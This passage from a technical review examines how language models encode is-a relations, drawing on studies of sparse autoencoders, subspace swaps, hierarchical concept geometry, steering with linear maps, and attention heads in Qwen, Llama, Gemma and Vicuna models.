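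Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, show how poorly ordinary SAEs can track classes. They taught the model GPT-2 small some facts about 18 animals, then tried to read off each animal's class, such as mammal or bird, from the most active feature. Features picked from ordinary SAEs gave the right class for 53% of questions. Features from an SAE trained to activate a broad class's feature whenever a narrower class's feature was active were right for 87%. They did not measure how much of the difference was due to absorption.

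Researchers disagree about whether larger SAEs would solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) argue that general features should return once an SAE is large enough and is allowed to use enough features at once. With room for only two features, an SAE might learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and have no feature for pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

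They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and tested them on word prefixes, places and species. At every level of these hierarchies, the two largest sizes gave the best average results. A feature for words beginning with "a" got worse at intermediate sizes and then recovered. However, they used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and have not tested the theory on residual streams.

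When no general feature fires, the cause isn't always absorption either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that some SAEs have no feature for the general concept at all. A test that checks only whether the bird feature is on can also miss absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe a "soft" form, found in SAEs trained on visual data, in which the general feature weakens as the narrower one strengthens but never fully switches off.

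Zhang and colleagues did not measure absorption, so it may or may not have contributed to their SAEs' low scores. DAS avoids this problem because it has no penalty on activity.

### Which layers to change

Both Qwen models have 36 layers. Swaps in the earliest layers rarely changed the class. Cause rose through the middle layers and often peaked there or in the middle-to-late layers. In the last layers, Iso was often high, but Cause could fall almost to zero.

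This fits the earlier account of recall, in which attention heads move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. After that, a swap at the subject comes too late to change the answer, so the high Iso shows only that the swap has little effect. Huang and colleagues also found that a city's country became easier to separate from its other attributes in later layers of Llama-2-7B, with Iso for the country subspace rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

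Swapping smaller subspaces in several neighbouring layers worked better than one large swap. These are the best results for Qwen3-8B:

| Relation | Swap | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance-of | MDAS, layer 17 | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 |
| Instance-of | DAS, layers 24–27 | 0.577 | 0.756 | 0.667 |
| Subclass-of | MDAS, layer 18 | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.513 |
| Subclass-of | MDAS, layers 22–25 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.565 |

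The four-layer swaps changed 512 dimensions in each layer, an eighth of the space. For "instance of", swapping 256 dimensions in each of four layers also worked better than swapping 512 in each of two. The total is the same in both cases, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the gain.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a few consecutive layers capture the relevant computation better than any single layer. One possible reason is that later layers rebuild the original class from the rest of the subject's vector, and repeated swaps undo this. Their experiments don't test that explanation.

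### Should the other facts stay the same?

Some classes were much easier to change cleanly than others. Airports, cities, countries and currencies did well for instance-of in both models, while broad classes such as food, material and body of water did badly for subclass-of. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the easier classes have more regular sets of attributes, such as the codes and locations of airports.

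A class that was easy to replace was not necessarily easy to insert. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.27. In Qwen3-8B, swapping from an academic journal into an animal scored 0.742, while the reverse scored 0.194. Different questions could account for some of the gap, because the questions about other facts always concern the base subject, which changes with the direction of the swap.

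Iso counts any change in another fact as damage, but a thing's class partly determines what else is true of it. MIOE's questions about birds and fish, for example, cover their habitat and main food. If a swap made the model treat a sparrow as a fish and then say that it lives in water, Iso would record a failure, even though a model that uses property inheritance should give that answer. The Amsterdam example has the same problem, because countries don't normally belong to other countries.

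A low Iso score can therefore mean either that the model mixes the class with unrelated facts or that it uses the class to infer other facts. Researchers could distinguish these cases by scoring facts that don't follow from the class, such as the year a city was founded, separately from facts that do.

Some of the subclass-of questions are also about the hierarchy. For 32 of the 39 classes, the "other facts" include the subject's subclasses, and for five they include its parent taxon, the next group up in biological classification. A subspace that carried a subject's place in the hierarchy might well change these answers too.

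The results by class fit this suspicion. Zhang and colleagues list seven classes whose members were easy to change in both models: animal organ, flower, measuring instrument, medical device, organization, theory and tree. Five of these (all but organization and theory) are among the seven classes with no question about subclasses. With so few classes this is only suggestive, but the low Iso for subclass-of may partly reflect the choice of questions.

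Finally, the class may be separable in a way that DAS and the masks can't find, because both make linear swaps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition in which methods with non-linear steps were substantially better at locating variables inside models. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the models entangle these facts or the methods are too imprecise to separate them.

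### Comparing the two relations

The higher score for instance-of (0.592, against 0.513 for subclass-of) is weak evidence that models separate it more cleanly from other facts, because about four-fifths of the gap comes from Iso, which depends on different questions for the two relations. The Cause scores, which are more comparable, differ by only 0.031.

For Qwen3-8B, MDAS also trained with more examples of facts to preserve for instance-of (70,872) than for subclass-of (31,720). The relation that scores higher also varies. With new wordings, the best MDAS subspaces in Qwen3-4B scored 0.555 for instance-of and 0.566 for subclass-of.

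The data don't separate the two relations perfectly. The instance-of set has 20 subjects in the class "animal". The questions about them are about taxonomic rank and gestation period, so the subjects are presumably species rather than individual animals, and their relation to "animal" is subclass-of. Algorithm, disease, protein and software appear as classes in both the instance-of and subclass-of sets.

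Even with matched data, comparing scores wouldn't show whether the two relations share a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each relation, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports testing one relation's subspace on the other. MIOE therefore doesn't show whether the two relations share a representation.

A simple extension would be to test whether the subspace trained to turn Amsterdam from a city into a country could also turn a sparrow from a bird into a fish at the same layer.

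Testing whether the instance-of subspace also affects subclass-of answers would require a control, because the subspaces are so large. If two 2,048-dimensional subspaces are chosen at random in a 4,096-dimensional space, a direction from one has on average half of its squared length inside the other. The instance-of subspace could therefore affect subclass-of answers just because of its size. A fair control would be a subspace of the same size trained on an unrelated fact, such as an object's colour. If the instance-of subspace changed the model's answer about a sparrow's class much more often than the colour subspace did, that would be evidence of sharing between the two relations.

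## Do different subject areas share one is-a representation?

Zhang and colleagues trained their subspaces on animals, cities and software together, so their results don't show whether each subject area has its own subspace. Other researchers have compared how models arrange classes in different areas and tested whether directions found in one area change a model's answers in another.

### Right angles between wide and narrow classes

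*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that class hierarchies of every kind have the same geometry, in which the vector for a broad class is perpendicular to whatever a narrower class adds to it. For example, if the vector for "animal" is (2, 0), "bird" is (2, 1) and "fish" is (2, −1), then bird adds (0, 1) to animal and fish adds (0, −1), both of which are perpendicular to (2, 0).

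The researchers derived this from a definition in which a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the model's final state makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between birds and fish. In the example, adding (2, 0) raises both scores by 4, because its dot product with both (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 4. They proved that if such vectors exist, they must form the right angles.

To test the prediction, they used Gemma-2B's output vectors, which the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each token. They rescaled these vectors so that the vocabulary spread out equally in all directions, then estimated a vector for each of 593 noun classes from WordNet. The cosine between a parent class's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own was close to 0, as predicted. When they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen class, the cosine was far from 0.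 Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

They also added the vector for the contrast between plants and animals to the final state. The average logit difference between animal and plant words rose by 5.1, while the difference between reptile and mammal words changed by only −0.06. But they added the vector at the model's last step, where the logits are just dot products, so the change is the same for every prompt and involves none of the model's layers.

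### What else produces the right angles

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern where it shouldn't appear. The pattern appeared for nonsense categories, for joy and sadness (which ought to point in opposite directions), and for random output vectors from an untrained model. This is partly because the rescaling pushes the vectors for different words towards right angles. It is also because Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

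The pattern can appear even when the words in a class have nothing in common. For example, three arbitrary words could have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an invented class containing them could have their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as its vector. Subtracting the class vector from the first word's vector gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to the class vector.

Park and colleagues' controls partly answer this question. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained if they estimated each class from all of its words. They then estimated every class from its own random 70%, so the parent's sample lacked some of the child's words. The shuffled vectors now gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones still gave cosines near 0. The real cosines probably stayed near 0 because words in the same class have similar vectors, so leaving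 some out barely changes the estimate. The right angles therefore depend on meaning, but perhaps only because related words have similar vectors.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, traced that similarity to which words appear near each other in text. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often, and the association falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. This pattern alone predicts how simple word vectors should be organised. For example, bird, fish, flower and tree might each have an association of 2 with themselves, 0.2 with the other word in their branch and 0 with the words in the other branch. The contrast between animals and plants would then have a strength of 2 + 0.2 − 0 − 0 = 2.2, and the contrast between birds and fish a strength of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The broadest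 division is the strongest, and each finer level is weaker than the one above it.

They found this order in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. They also built vectors directly from their formula for association, ran Park and colleagues' test on them, and found at least approximate right angles there too. No language model produced those vectors and nothing uses them to draw inferences, so right angles alone aren't evidence of an is-a mechanism.

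Both studies looked at output vectors, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the layers before the output, with a cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child and about 0 between the parent and what the child adds. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found similarities between models that they could not reduce to co-occurrence, so co-occurrence may not fully explain how models arrange concepts. However, they compared models rather than subject areas.

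### Distance without direction

Similarity also can't show which of two classes is wider. The right angles would in principle show this. In the first example, subtracting animal from bird gives a vector perpendicular to animal, but subtracting bird from animal gives (0, −1), which is not perpendicular to bird.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether concept vectors show which of two concepts is the wider one. The test used mathematics, where definitions settle which class contains which. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. Gangloff represented each of 97 kinds of mathematical structure by a model's average activation on short texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. In four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, texts about one structure scored higher on the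 vectors of closely related structures, a pattern that statistics on the words in the texts reproduced. But the scores gave the correct direction, from the narrower structure to the wider one, in only 54–59% of 520 pairs, which was not clearly better than chance. The right angles that Park and colleagues reported also did not hold for these concepts.

The models did have the missing information. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, such as "S₃ is an abelian group" (S₃ is a non-abelian group), and tested it on structures left out of its training. It separated true statements from near misses like this one with a score of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance. So true instance-of statements have something in common across many kinds of structure, but that may simply be their truth, and this evidence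 comes only from decoding.

### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of sharing between subject areas. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), finds parent directions in the middle layers and then steers the model with them. The researchers built hierarchies for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. One chain goes from Cairo to Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa, and another from Lionel Messi to soccer player and athlete. They used four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and, for each model, kept only the facts it could already answer.

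For the link from cities to countries in Llama 3.1 8B, the method works like this:

1. Take the vector s at the last token of a city's name in layer 12, and the average vector o over the tokens of its country's name in layer 21. Use eight such pairs to estimate a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, in much the same way as Hernandez and colleagues did.
2. Compute W†, an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the 160 directions on which W acts most strongly.
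3. For each country, compute W†(o − b) for its cities, average the results and scale the average to length one. This gives the country's direction v.
4. To decode a city's country, pick the v that has the largest dot product with the city's vector.
5. To steer Tokyo from Japan to France, replace the vector h at "Tokyo" in every layer with h + β‖h‖(v_France − v_Japan), where ‖h‖ is the length of h and β is 0.085. The edit succeeds if the model now gives France a higher probability than Japan.

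The inverse in step 2 has to be low-rank because an exact one would magnify noise. Suppose W doubles one coordinate and multiplies another by 0.01. An exact inverse would halve the first and multiply the second by 100, so a small error in o could outweigh the rest of the result. A low-rank inverse avoids this by dropping the second coordinate.

The researchers tested each map on branches of the hierarchy that were not used to fit it. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Averaged over the five areas, LHE decoded 75% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B and steered successfully in 56% of cases. Using the average vector of a parent's children as the parent's direction gave 40% and 16%. Random directions of the same size almost never worked. The maps therefore carry over to new classes within an area.

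The steering is less precise than it appears from the 56% success rate. An edit counts as a success if the model ranks France above Japan, even if France isn't the model's answer. In a related test, the new parent ranked first among all the options in 31% of cases. The edits also made 21% of the model's correct answers wrong for items that belonged to neither the old parent nor the new one.

Steering only in layers 1–10 still succeeded in 40% of cases, but steering only in layers 12–21 succeeded in just 4%. The map starts from layer 12, so by the layer where LHE measures the parent information at the child's position, the model no longer seems to depend much on it. Attention heads may already have moved that information elsewhere, as in the earlier account of recall.

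A gap between decoding and steering can also partly reflect the form of the prompt. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions that asked for an item's "higher-level label". With plain sentences such as "Lionel Messi is a" instead, steering in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56% to 80%, while decoding barely changed.

### One map or twelve

By default, LHE fits a separate map for each subject area and each level of its hierarchy, 12 in all. Sakata and colleagues compared this with a single global map for everything:

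| Model | Global map: decoding | Global map: steering | Separate maps: decoding | Separate maps: steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the global map kept most of the decoding performance but lost over a third of the steering effect. Using a separate map for each subject area, shared across levels, recovered most of that loss (0.51), while using a separate map for each level, shared across areas, did not (0.38). The researchers conclude that the directions that affect behaviour depend more on the subject area than on the level.

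This contrast is strong in only one of the four models. In the other three, the global map's steering score was within 0.04 of the score for separate maps, and in Qwen3 8B the global map scored slightly higher. The comparison also disadvantaged the global map. The researchers fitted it on eight examples in total (four for Qwen3 14B), so at least four of the 12 kinds of link had no example, whereas each separate map had eight. The global map's examples also included facts that the model might not have known.

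However, a global map could work well even if the areas don't share a representation. It could contain some directions for people and others for organisms, just as Rai, Geva and Yao's single circuit for a mixture of tasks combined the connections for both. The global map also doesn't replace the separate parent directions, since step 3 still computes one for each parent.

A better test is to fit a map on one area and use it on another, which Sakata and colleagues did for every pair of areas. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding remained fairly accurate for many pairs, but steering success dropped sharply, to almost zero for some pairs. The maps' strongest input directions also overlapped less between areas than within them. This is the best evidence that the areas use different subspaces.

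The researchers infer that several areas share some cues for decoding a parent, but not the features that affect the answer. Partial overlap could produce the same results. Suppose the map for people gives a direction for "mammal" with only one-fifth of its length along the direction the model uses. That may be enough to pick out mammals from the other options, because decoding only needs the right parent to score consistently higher than the rest. But a push of fixed size would move the vector only a fifth as far along the model's direction. Trying stronger pushes, and checking that they don't damage other answers, would help distinguish a weakly shared subspace from a separate one.

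### Whether the separate subspaces have the same shape

Sakata and colleagues also argue that the subspaces, although separate, are organised similarly inside. In two-dimensional plots of the parent directions for both organisms and people, members of the same branch cluster together, and the levels within a branch tend to separate.

They measured the similarity with persistent homology, which treats each vector as a point, grows a ball around every point, and records the sizes at which groups merge and loops appear or disappear. Two clouds of points with similar records have similar shapes, even if no point in one corresponds to any point in the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean distance between records was 1.88 for two hierarchical areas and 4.87 for a hierarchical area and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and nouns drawn from four collections of text, such as film reviews and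 questions about programming.

This is weak evidence of a common is-a structure because the parent directions were put through the map's inverse, averaged and rescaled, while the vectors for the baseline nouns came straight from the model. The records depend on distances, so vectors processed the same way might look alike whether or not they form a hierarchy. A fairer control would put an unrelated relation, such as people and their birthplaces, through the same steps.

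The records also don't show which concept each point represents. Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11. The balls join the points into two pairs when they span a gap of 1, then join the pairs when they span a gap of 9. The record is the same whether the points in order are sparrow, robin, salmon and trout or sparrow, salmon, robin and trout, although only the first order pairs the birds together. Stronger evidence would be a simple mapping from one area's subspace to another's that matched professions to groups of animals and people to species, and that also correctly placed concepts not used to fit it. The researchers did not report such a test.

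### Moving Tokyo to France

If a model uses its hierarchy to make inferences, changing Tokyo's country should also change its continent. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent, then asked separate questions about the country, region and continent. In some cases the new parent was in the same region as the old one, so the wider classes should have stayed the same. These are the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B:

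| Example of an edit | Country | Region | Continent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan to China | 0.42 | 0.85 (should stay) | 0.85 (should stay) |
| Japan to Turkey | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.85 (should stay) |
| Japan to France | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Sometimes an edit changed all the related answers as intended. After an edit designed to move Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model favoured Morocco over Israel, Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. In all four models, LHE changed more answers than the simpler methods did.

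An edit that does nothing also preserves the answers that should stay the same, so high scores on those answers don't show that the edit worked. Across the five areas, only 35% of the answers that should have changed did. In 86% of the failures, the model's top choice was the same as before the edit.

The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that the model infers the continent from the country. The edits were meant to change the country, but they changed the continent twice as often. In at least a third of cases, the model ranked the new continent above the old one but still ranked the old country above the new one. The gap was larger for people. When the new profession belonged to a different wider group, the edits to Llama 3.1 8B changed the person's profession in 4% of cases and the wider group in 71%.

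The way LHE builds its directions may explain this. The direction for France comes from French cities, which are also European cities. Subtracting the direction for Japan and adding the one for France could replace "Asian" with "European" at the same time, without any inference. The continent might change more often because a smaller push is enough to change it. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change spreads upwards step by step.

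Researchers could use the right angles that Park and colleagues described to design a stricter test. They could remove the edit's component along the direction from Asia to Europe, leaving only what distinguishes France from other European countries and Japan from other Asian ones. If Tokyo's continent still changed to Europe whenever its country changed to France, the model would probably be deriving the continent from the country.

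### A model that is hard to steer

Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, has the widest gap between decoding and steering. With separate maps, LHE decoded 76% of organisms' parents, but adding the directions steered the answer successfully in only 12% of cases.

When researchers edited an organism's parent class in Qwen3 14B, the edits succeeded 82% of the time if the new parent belonged to the same wider group as the old one, but only 2% of the time if it belonged to a different group. Even in those cross-group edits, the wider group itself changed in 80% of cases. So LHE's directions can steer the model, moving an organism between neighbouring classes or into a different wider group, but they rarely move it into a particular narrow class within a different group. These edits used fewer items and slightly different prompts from the main test, which may account for some of the difference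 from 12%.

### Subject area or relation?

Sakata and colleagues treat all their links as parent-child relations, but the five subject areas don't all use the same relation. Tokyo is part of Japan. Lionel Messi is an instance of soccer player, and Toyota is an instance of automotive company. Panthers are a subclass of Carnivora, an order of mammals. Research topics belong to wider fields, which is closer to part-of than to is-a, although the sentence version of the prompts used "is a" for them. When a map fitted on places fails to steer organisms, the reason could be the change in subject area, the change in relation, or both.

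People and organisations allow a partial comparison of relations within one area, because their lowest link is instance-of and the next is subclass-of. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a single map for both levels worked almost as well as steering with two separate maps, both for people (0.63 against 0.64) and for organisations (0.54 against 0.57). This is compatible with instance-of and subclass-of sharing a subspace within an area. But each single map drew on examples of both relations, so it could have contained separate directions for each.

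Researchers could separate the effects of relation and subject area by testing items that have several relations, such as Tokyo, which is part of Japan and an instance of city. They could fit one map on cities and their countries and another on people and their professions, then compare how well each steers Tokyo from "city" to "river". The relation matters more if the map for people works better, and the subject area matters more if the map for countries does.

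## Do different relations use the same attention heads?

In Sakata and colleagues' experiments, the relation often changed along with the subject area, so it was hard to tell which one mattered. Other researchers have varied the relation while keeping the task the same, and found that different relations share many attention heads. But in the largest of these comparisons, the shared heads make the model copy words from earlier in the prompt, which is different from working out what class something belongs to.

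### Heads that copy a distracting answer

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) searched for the attention heads that make language models repeat words from the prompt, and found largely different heads for different relations. They called this tendency to repeat words contextual entrainment. In Llama-3.1-8B and four other models, any word in the prompt became more likely to appear in the answer, even a random one such as "Promotion" placed before a question about the colour of mangoes. They traced the effect to 3–10% of the heads, and setting those heads to zero greatly reduced it. Each relation may therefore have its own copying mechanism.

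Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that idea on Llama-3.1-8B with 19 narrow relations in four families:

- **Taxonomy:** kinds of animals, plants, artefacts, foods and vehicles, such as sparrow and bird
- **Part-whole:** component and object, member and collection, portion and whole, object and material, body part and body
- **Attribute:** colour, shape, material, temperature and size
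- **Association:** country and capital, profession and workplace, sport and equipment, task and tool

The taxonomy pairs are all subclass-of pairs. The "member and collection" relation covers membership in a group, such as a player on a team. None of the 19 relations is instance-of.

Each test compares a clean prompt with one that opens with a true but irrelevant fact. For example, "The sparrow is a kind of" becomes "The salmon is a kind of fish. The sparrow is a kind of". The researchers measured the margin, which is the score for the correct answer ("bird") minus the score for the distractor ("fish"). Suppose the margin is 3 on the clean prompt, 1 with the distracting sentence, and 2.5 with that sentence but some heads ablated. Normalised recovery is the share of the lost margin that the ablation restores:

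(2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.75.

A score of 1 means the ablation exactly cancels the distraction, and a higher score means the margin is larger than on the clean prompt.

Some relations are easier to repair than others, so Zheng and Shi calculated a centred transfer for each set of heads, which is its recovery on a relation minus the average recovery of all the sets on that relation. If the average is 0.60, a set that scores 0.75 has a centred transfer of +0.15.

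To find the heads, they trained head masks, as described earlier, to favour heads whose removal raised the margin. They kept the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. They tested each set only on the 1,722 of 2,280 prompts where the model originally favoured the correct answer and the distractor lowered the margin by at least 0.5.

### How far the copying heads transfer

The heads worked best on the relation they came from:

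| Heads found on | Centred transfer | Normalised recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same narrow relation | +0.512 | 1.404 |
| Another relation in the same family | +0.069 | 0.956 |
| A relation in a different family | −0.054 | 0.838 |

Heads from another family still restored about 84% of the lost margin, only slightly less than the average set did, so the negative figure doesn't mean that they failed. Ablating 80 random heads made the margin slightly worse (−0.091). Most of the copying effect therefore depends on heads that matter for very different relations.

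The advantage of staying within a family is small and uncertain. The gap between +0.069 and −0.054 is 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.236. Relations in the same family also tend to share wording. Every taxonomy prompt uses "is a kind of", "is a type of" or "is classified as", so the advantage could come from similar sentences instead of similar relations.

In a separate test, wording mattered more for taxonomy than for the other three families. When the researchers found heads with one sentence template and tested them with the other, recovery fell 44% for taxonomy, from 1.721 to 0.968, and 11–14% for the other families.

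Zheng and Shi also searched for heads on a mixture of all the relations, and on a mixture of the relations within each family. These are the results for taxonomy and part-whole, with the average over all the relations:

| Source of the 80 heads | Taxonomy | Part-whole | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All relations | 1.531 | 1.028 | 1.464 |
| The same family | 0.943 | 0.925 | 1.306 |
| The same family, without the heads shared by all relations | 0.997 | 0.699 | 0.959 |
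| The same narrow relation | 1.361 | 1.069 | 1.404 |

Heads found by searching across all relations cancelled distraction in taxonomy prompts much better than heads found on taxonomy alone (1.531 versus 0.943). If taxonomy had its own copying mechanism, the heads found on taxonomy alone should have done at least as well.

But the taxonomy search that gave 0.943 may simply have ended with a poor set of heads. Searching on a single kind of taxonomy, such as animals, gave 1.361. And when the researchers replaced the shared heads in the taxonomy set with the next heads on the list, recovery rose slightly to 0.997, although this lowered the overall average. Such results also vary between runs. In a smaller test with eight relations and three random seeds, centred transfer within a family ranged from 0.071 to 0.276.

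The searches on single relations also found many of the shared heads. On average, about 33 of a single relation's 80 heads were also in the shared set, compared with the 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one of the 19 sets, but 19 random sets of 80 would include about 63 of them. Better evidence of sharing is that the heads found most often in the separate searches recovered 1.350, while rarely found heads recovered only 0.082.

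The general pattern also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found something similar for copying whole sentences. They searched for heads separately on each of 16 relations and counted a head as shared if at least eight searches selected it. Turning off these shared heads, 2–4% of the total, reduced the copying without hurting the models' performance.

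### Why these are not is-a heads

Removing the shared heads mostly didn't damage the model's ordinary answers. Zheng and Shi ablated them and tested the model on eight relations from another data set, using prompts with no distracting sentence. The correct answer was among the model's top three guesses 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% before the ablation. Ablating heads found on a single relation did more harm, lowering the figure to 78.5% on average. If the shared heads worked out relations, removing them should have damaged these answers too, so the relations instead share a way of copying from context.

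None of those eight relations was is-a. They included the colours of fruit, the countries of landmarks and the makers of products. But the design of the search gives two further reasons to think that it didn't find is-a heads:

- It selected heads whose removal improves the answer. A head that helps the model conclude that a sparrow is a bird would make the answer worse when removed, so the search would tend to leave it out.
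- "Bird" and "fish" are both categories, so a head that promotes category words in general would hardly change the margin.

However, the shared heads may do more than copy. The paper lists their "clean harm" as −0.990, which apparently means that ablating them raised the margin by about 1 even without a distracting sentence. That would explain how recovery can exceed 1. With the distractor, ablation raised the margin by 4.90. Subtracting 0.99 leaves 3.91, close to the 3.86 that the distractor had removed on average.

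A less disruptive test supports the same reading. The researchers replaced the heads' values with those from the last token of the clean prompt, rather than setting them to zero. This restored 60% of the lost margin, so the heads account for a good part of the distractor's effect.

### Selecting an item and naming its kind

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that require the model to use a relation. A typical prompt from their benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall (GAR), is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", and the answer is "animal". The model must find what Mary has, then recall what kind of thing it is.

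The benchmark draws on seven sets of facts: people's genders, kinds of things, uses of things, synonyms and antonyms, people's occupations, the countries of cities and the countries of landmarks. The facts about kinds use the subclass-of relation. The facts about gender, such as "John is a boy", use the instance-of relation, though it is labelled "isA". Combining these sets and varying the form of the question gives 384 tasks.

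The researchers traced circuits in Vicuna-33B, a version of Llama tuned on conversations. With 33 billion parameters, it is larger than most models in this research. They examined 100 of its errors on tasks answered with a word or phrase, and in 88 it had applied the right relation to the wrong item. In the example, this error would be answering "fruit", which is the correct category for John's apple but not for the item in question.

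In prompts like the example, the main circuit works as follows:

1. At the second "Mary", some heads collect information about "dog" from the earlier sentence.
2. Other heads carry this information to the final token.
3. A third group uses it to attend to "dog", and helps the next group do the same.
4. The last group, called predicting heads, attends to "dog" and writes "animal".

Each prompt also began with a worked example. Heads active at that example's answer send signals to the final token, where these signals help activate the heads in step 2.

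Ni and colleagues traced three tasks of this form, each with a different relation in the last step. In this table, 26.23 means head 23 in layer 26:

| Role | Country of a city | Use of a thing | Kind of a thing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the answer | 26.23 | 25.2 | 24.6, 28.8, 35.8 |
| Helping to attend to the right item | 18.13, 23.9 | 18.1, 18.13, 19.28 | 18.13, 19.28, 23.9 |
| Carrying information to the final token | 15.0, 17.32, 19.28 | 15.0, 17.32, 21.11, 24.27 | 14.7, 15.0, 21.11 |
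| Bringing signals from the worked example | 11.1, 12.18, 16.10 | 15.4, 16.10 | 15.4, 16.10 |

All three tasks share at least one head for every role except writing the answer, which uses different heads in each task. So in this model, the reused heads select an item and move information about it, while the step from "dog" to "animal" uses heads that don't appear in the circuits for countries or uses.

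This is the most detailed evidence on how heads divide this work, but it is limited. The researchers traced the circuits partly by hand, on tasks the model does well, and reported only the main branches. They compared lists of heads but did not test whether ablating the heads that write "animal" changes the answers about countries. A head missing from one list could still contribute slightly to that task.

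The traced circuits also provide no evidence about instance-of, because the prompts in all eight tasks that Ni and colleagues traced identify the owner by repeating a name. GAR has other prompts that would end "So the girl has a kind of", where the model must know that Mary is a girl (instance-of) and that a dog is an animal (subclass-of). By tracing those, researchers could check whether the heads that link Mary to "girl" also link "dog" to "animal".

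### Heads for true and false

Ni and colleagues also gave the model yes-or-no versions of the tasks. In one prompt, Tom has a car, Lisa a piano and John a sweater, and the question is whether the one who has the car is Lisa. Four heads were especially important across these tasks. Two of them, which the researchers call True heads (14.18 and 14.46), become active when the statement fits the premises. The other two, called False heads (15.51 and 14.0), become active when it doesn't.

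To test the heads, the researchers forced the True heads to attend to the relevant word and switched off the False heads when the correct answer was yes, and did the opposite when it was no. Accuracy rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B. Because the researchers used the correct answer to choose which heads to activate, these gains show that the heads can influence the verdict but don't establish that they normally determine it. When the researchers activated the wrong heads on 330 questions that Vicuna-33B had answered correctly, 131 of the answers flipped.

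The heads' activity also carried information about truth outside GAR. A small classifier given only the four heads' activations was about 87% accurate at telling whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and 86% accurate at telling whether factual statements are true. Guessing would score 50% on both.

Different relations share these heads. Like the verdict neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found, the heads may reflect the shared answer format. But the format isn't the whole explanation, because some of the same heads are active at the answer to the worked example in tasks that call for a word.

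### Moving an intermediate answer between relations

The clearest example of causal transfer between relations comes from geography prompts. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studies prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,". To answer "Ottawa", Gemma-2-27B has to identify Oshawa's country and then name that country's capital, although the prompt never mentions countries. Other prompts start with universities or landmarks, or ask for calling codes instead of capitals.

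The researchers took the output of two neighbouring heads in layer 24 on a prompt that maps universities to their countries' calling codes, and inserted it into a prompt that maps cities to their countries' capitals. Suppose the first prompt ends with EPFL, a Swiss university, and the second with Birmingham. If the heads carry only the country, the answer should change from London to Bern, but if they carry the first prompt's answer, the model's output should move towards Switzerland's calling code.

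After the swap, the predicted capital became the model's top answer in more than 40% of cases and was among its top ten in at least 73%. Before the swap, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The same heads therefore carry information about the country whether the model derives it from a city or a university, and whether the next step is to find a capital or a calling code. The effect was much weaker in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

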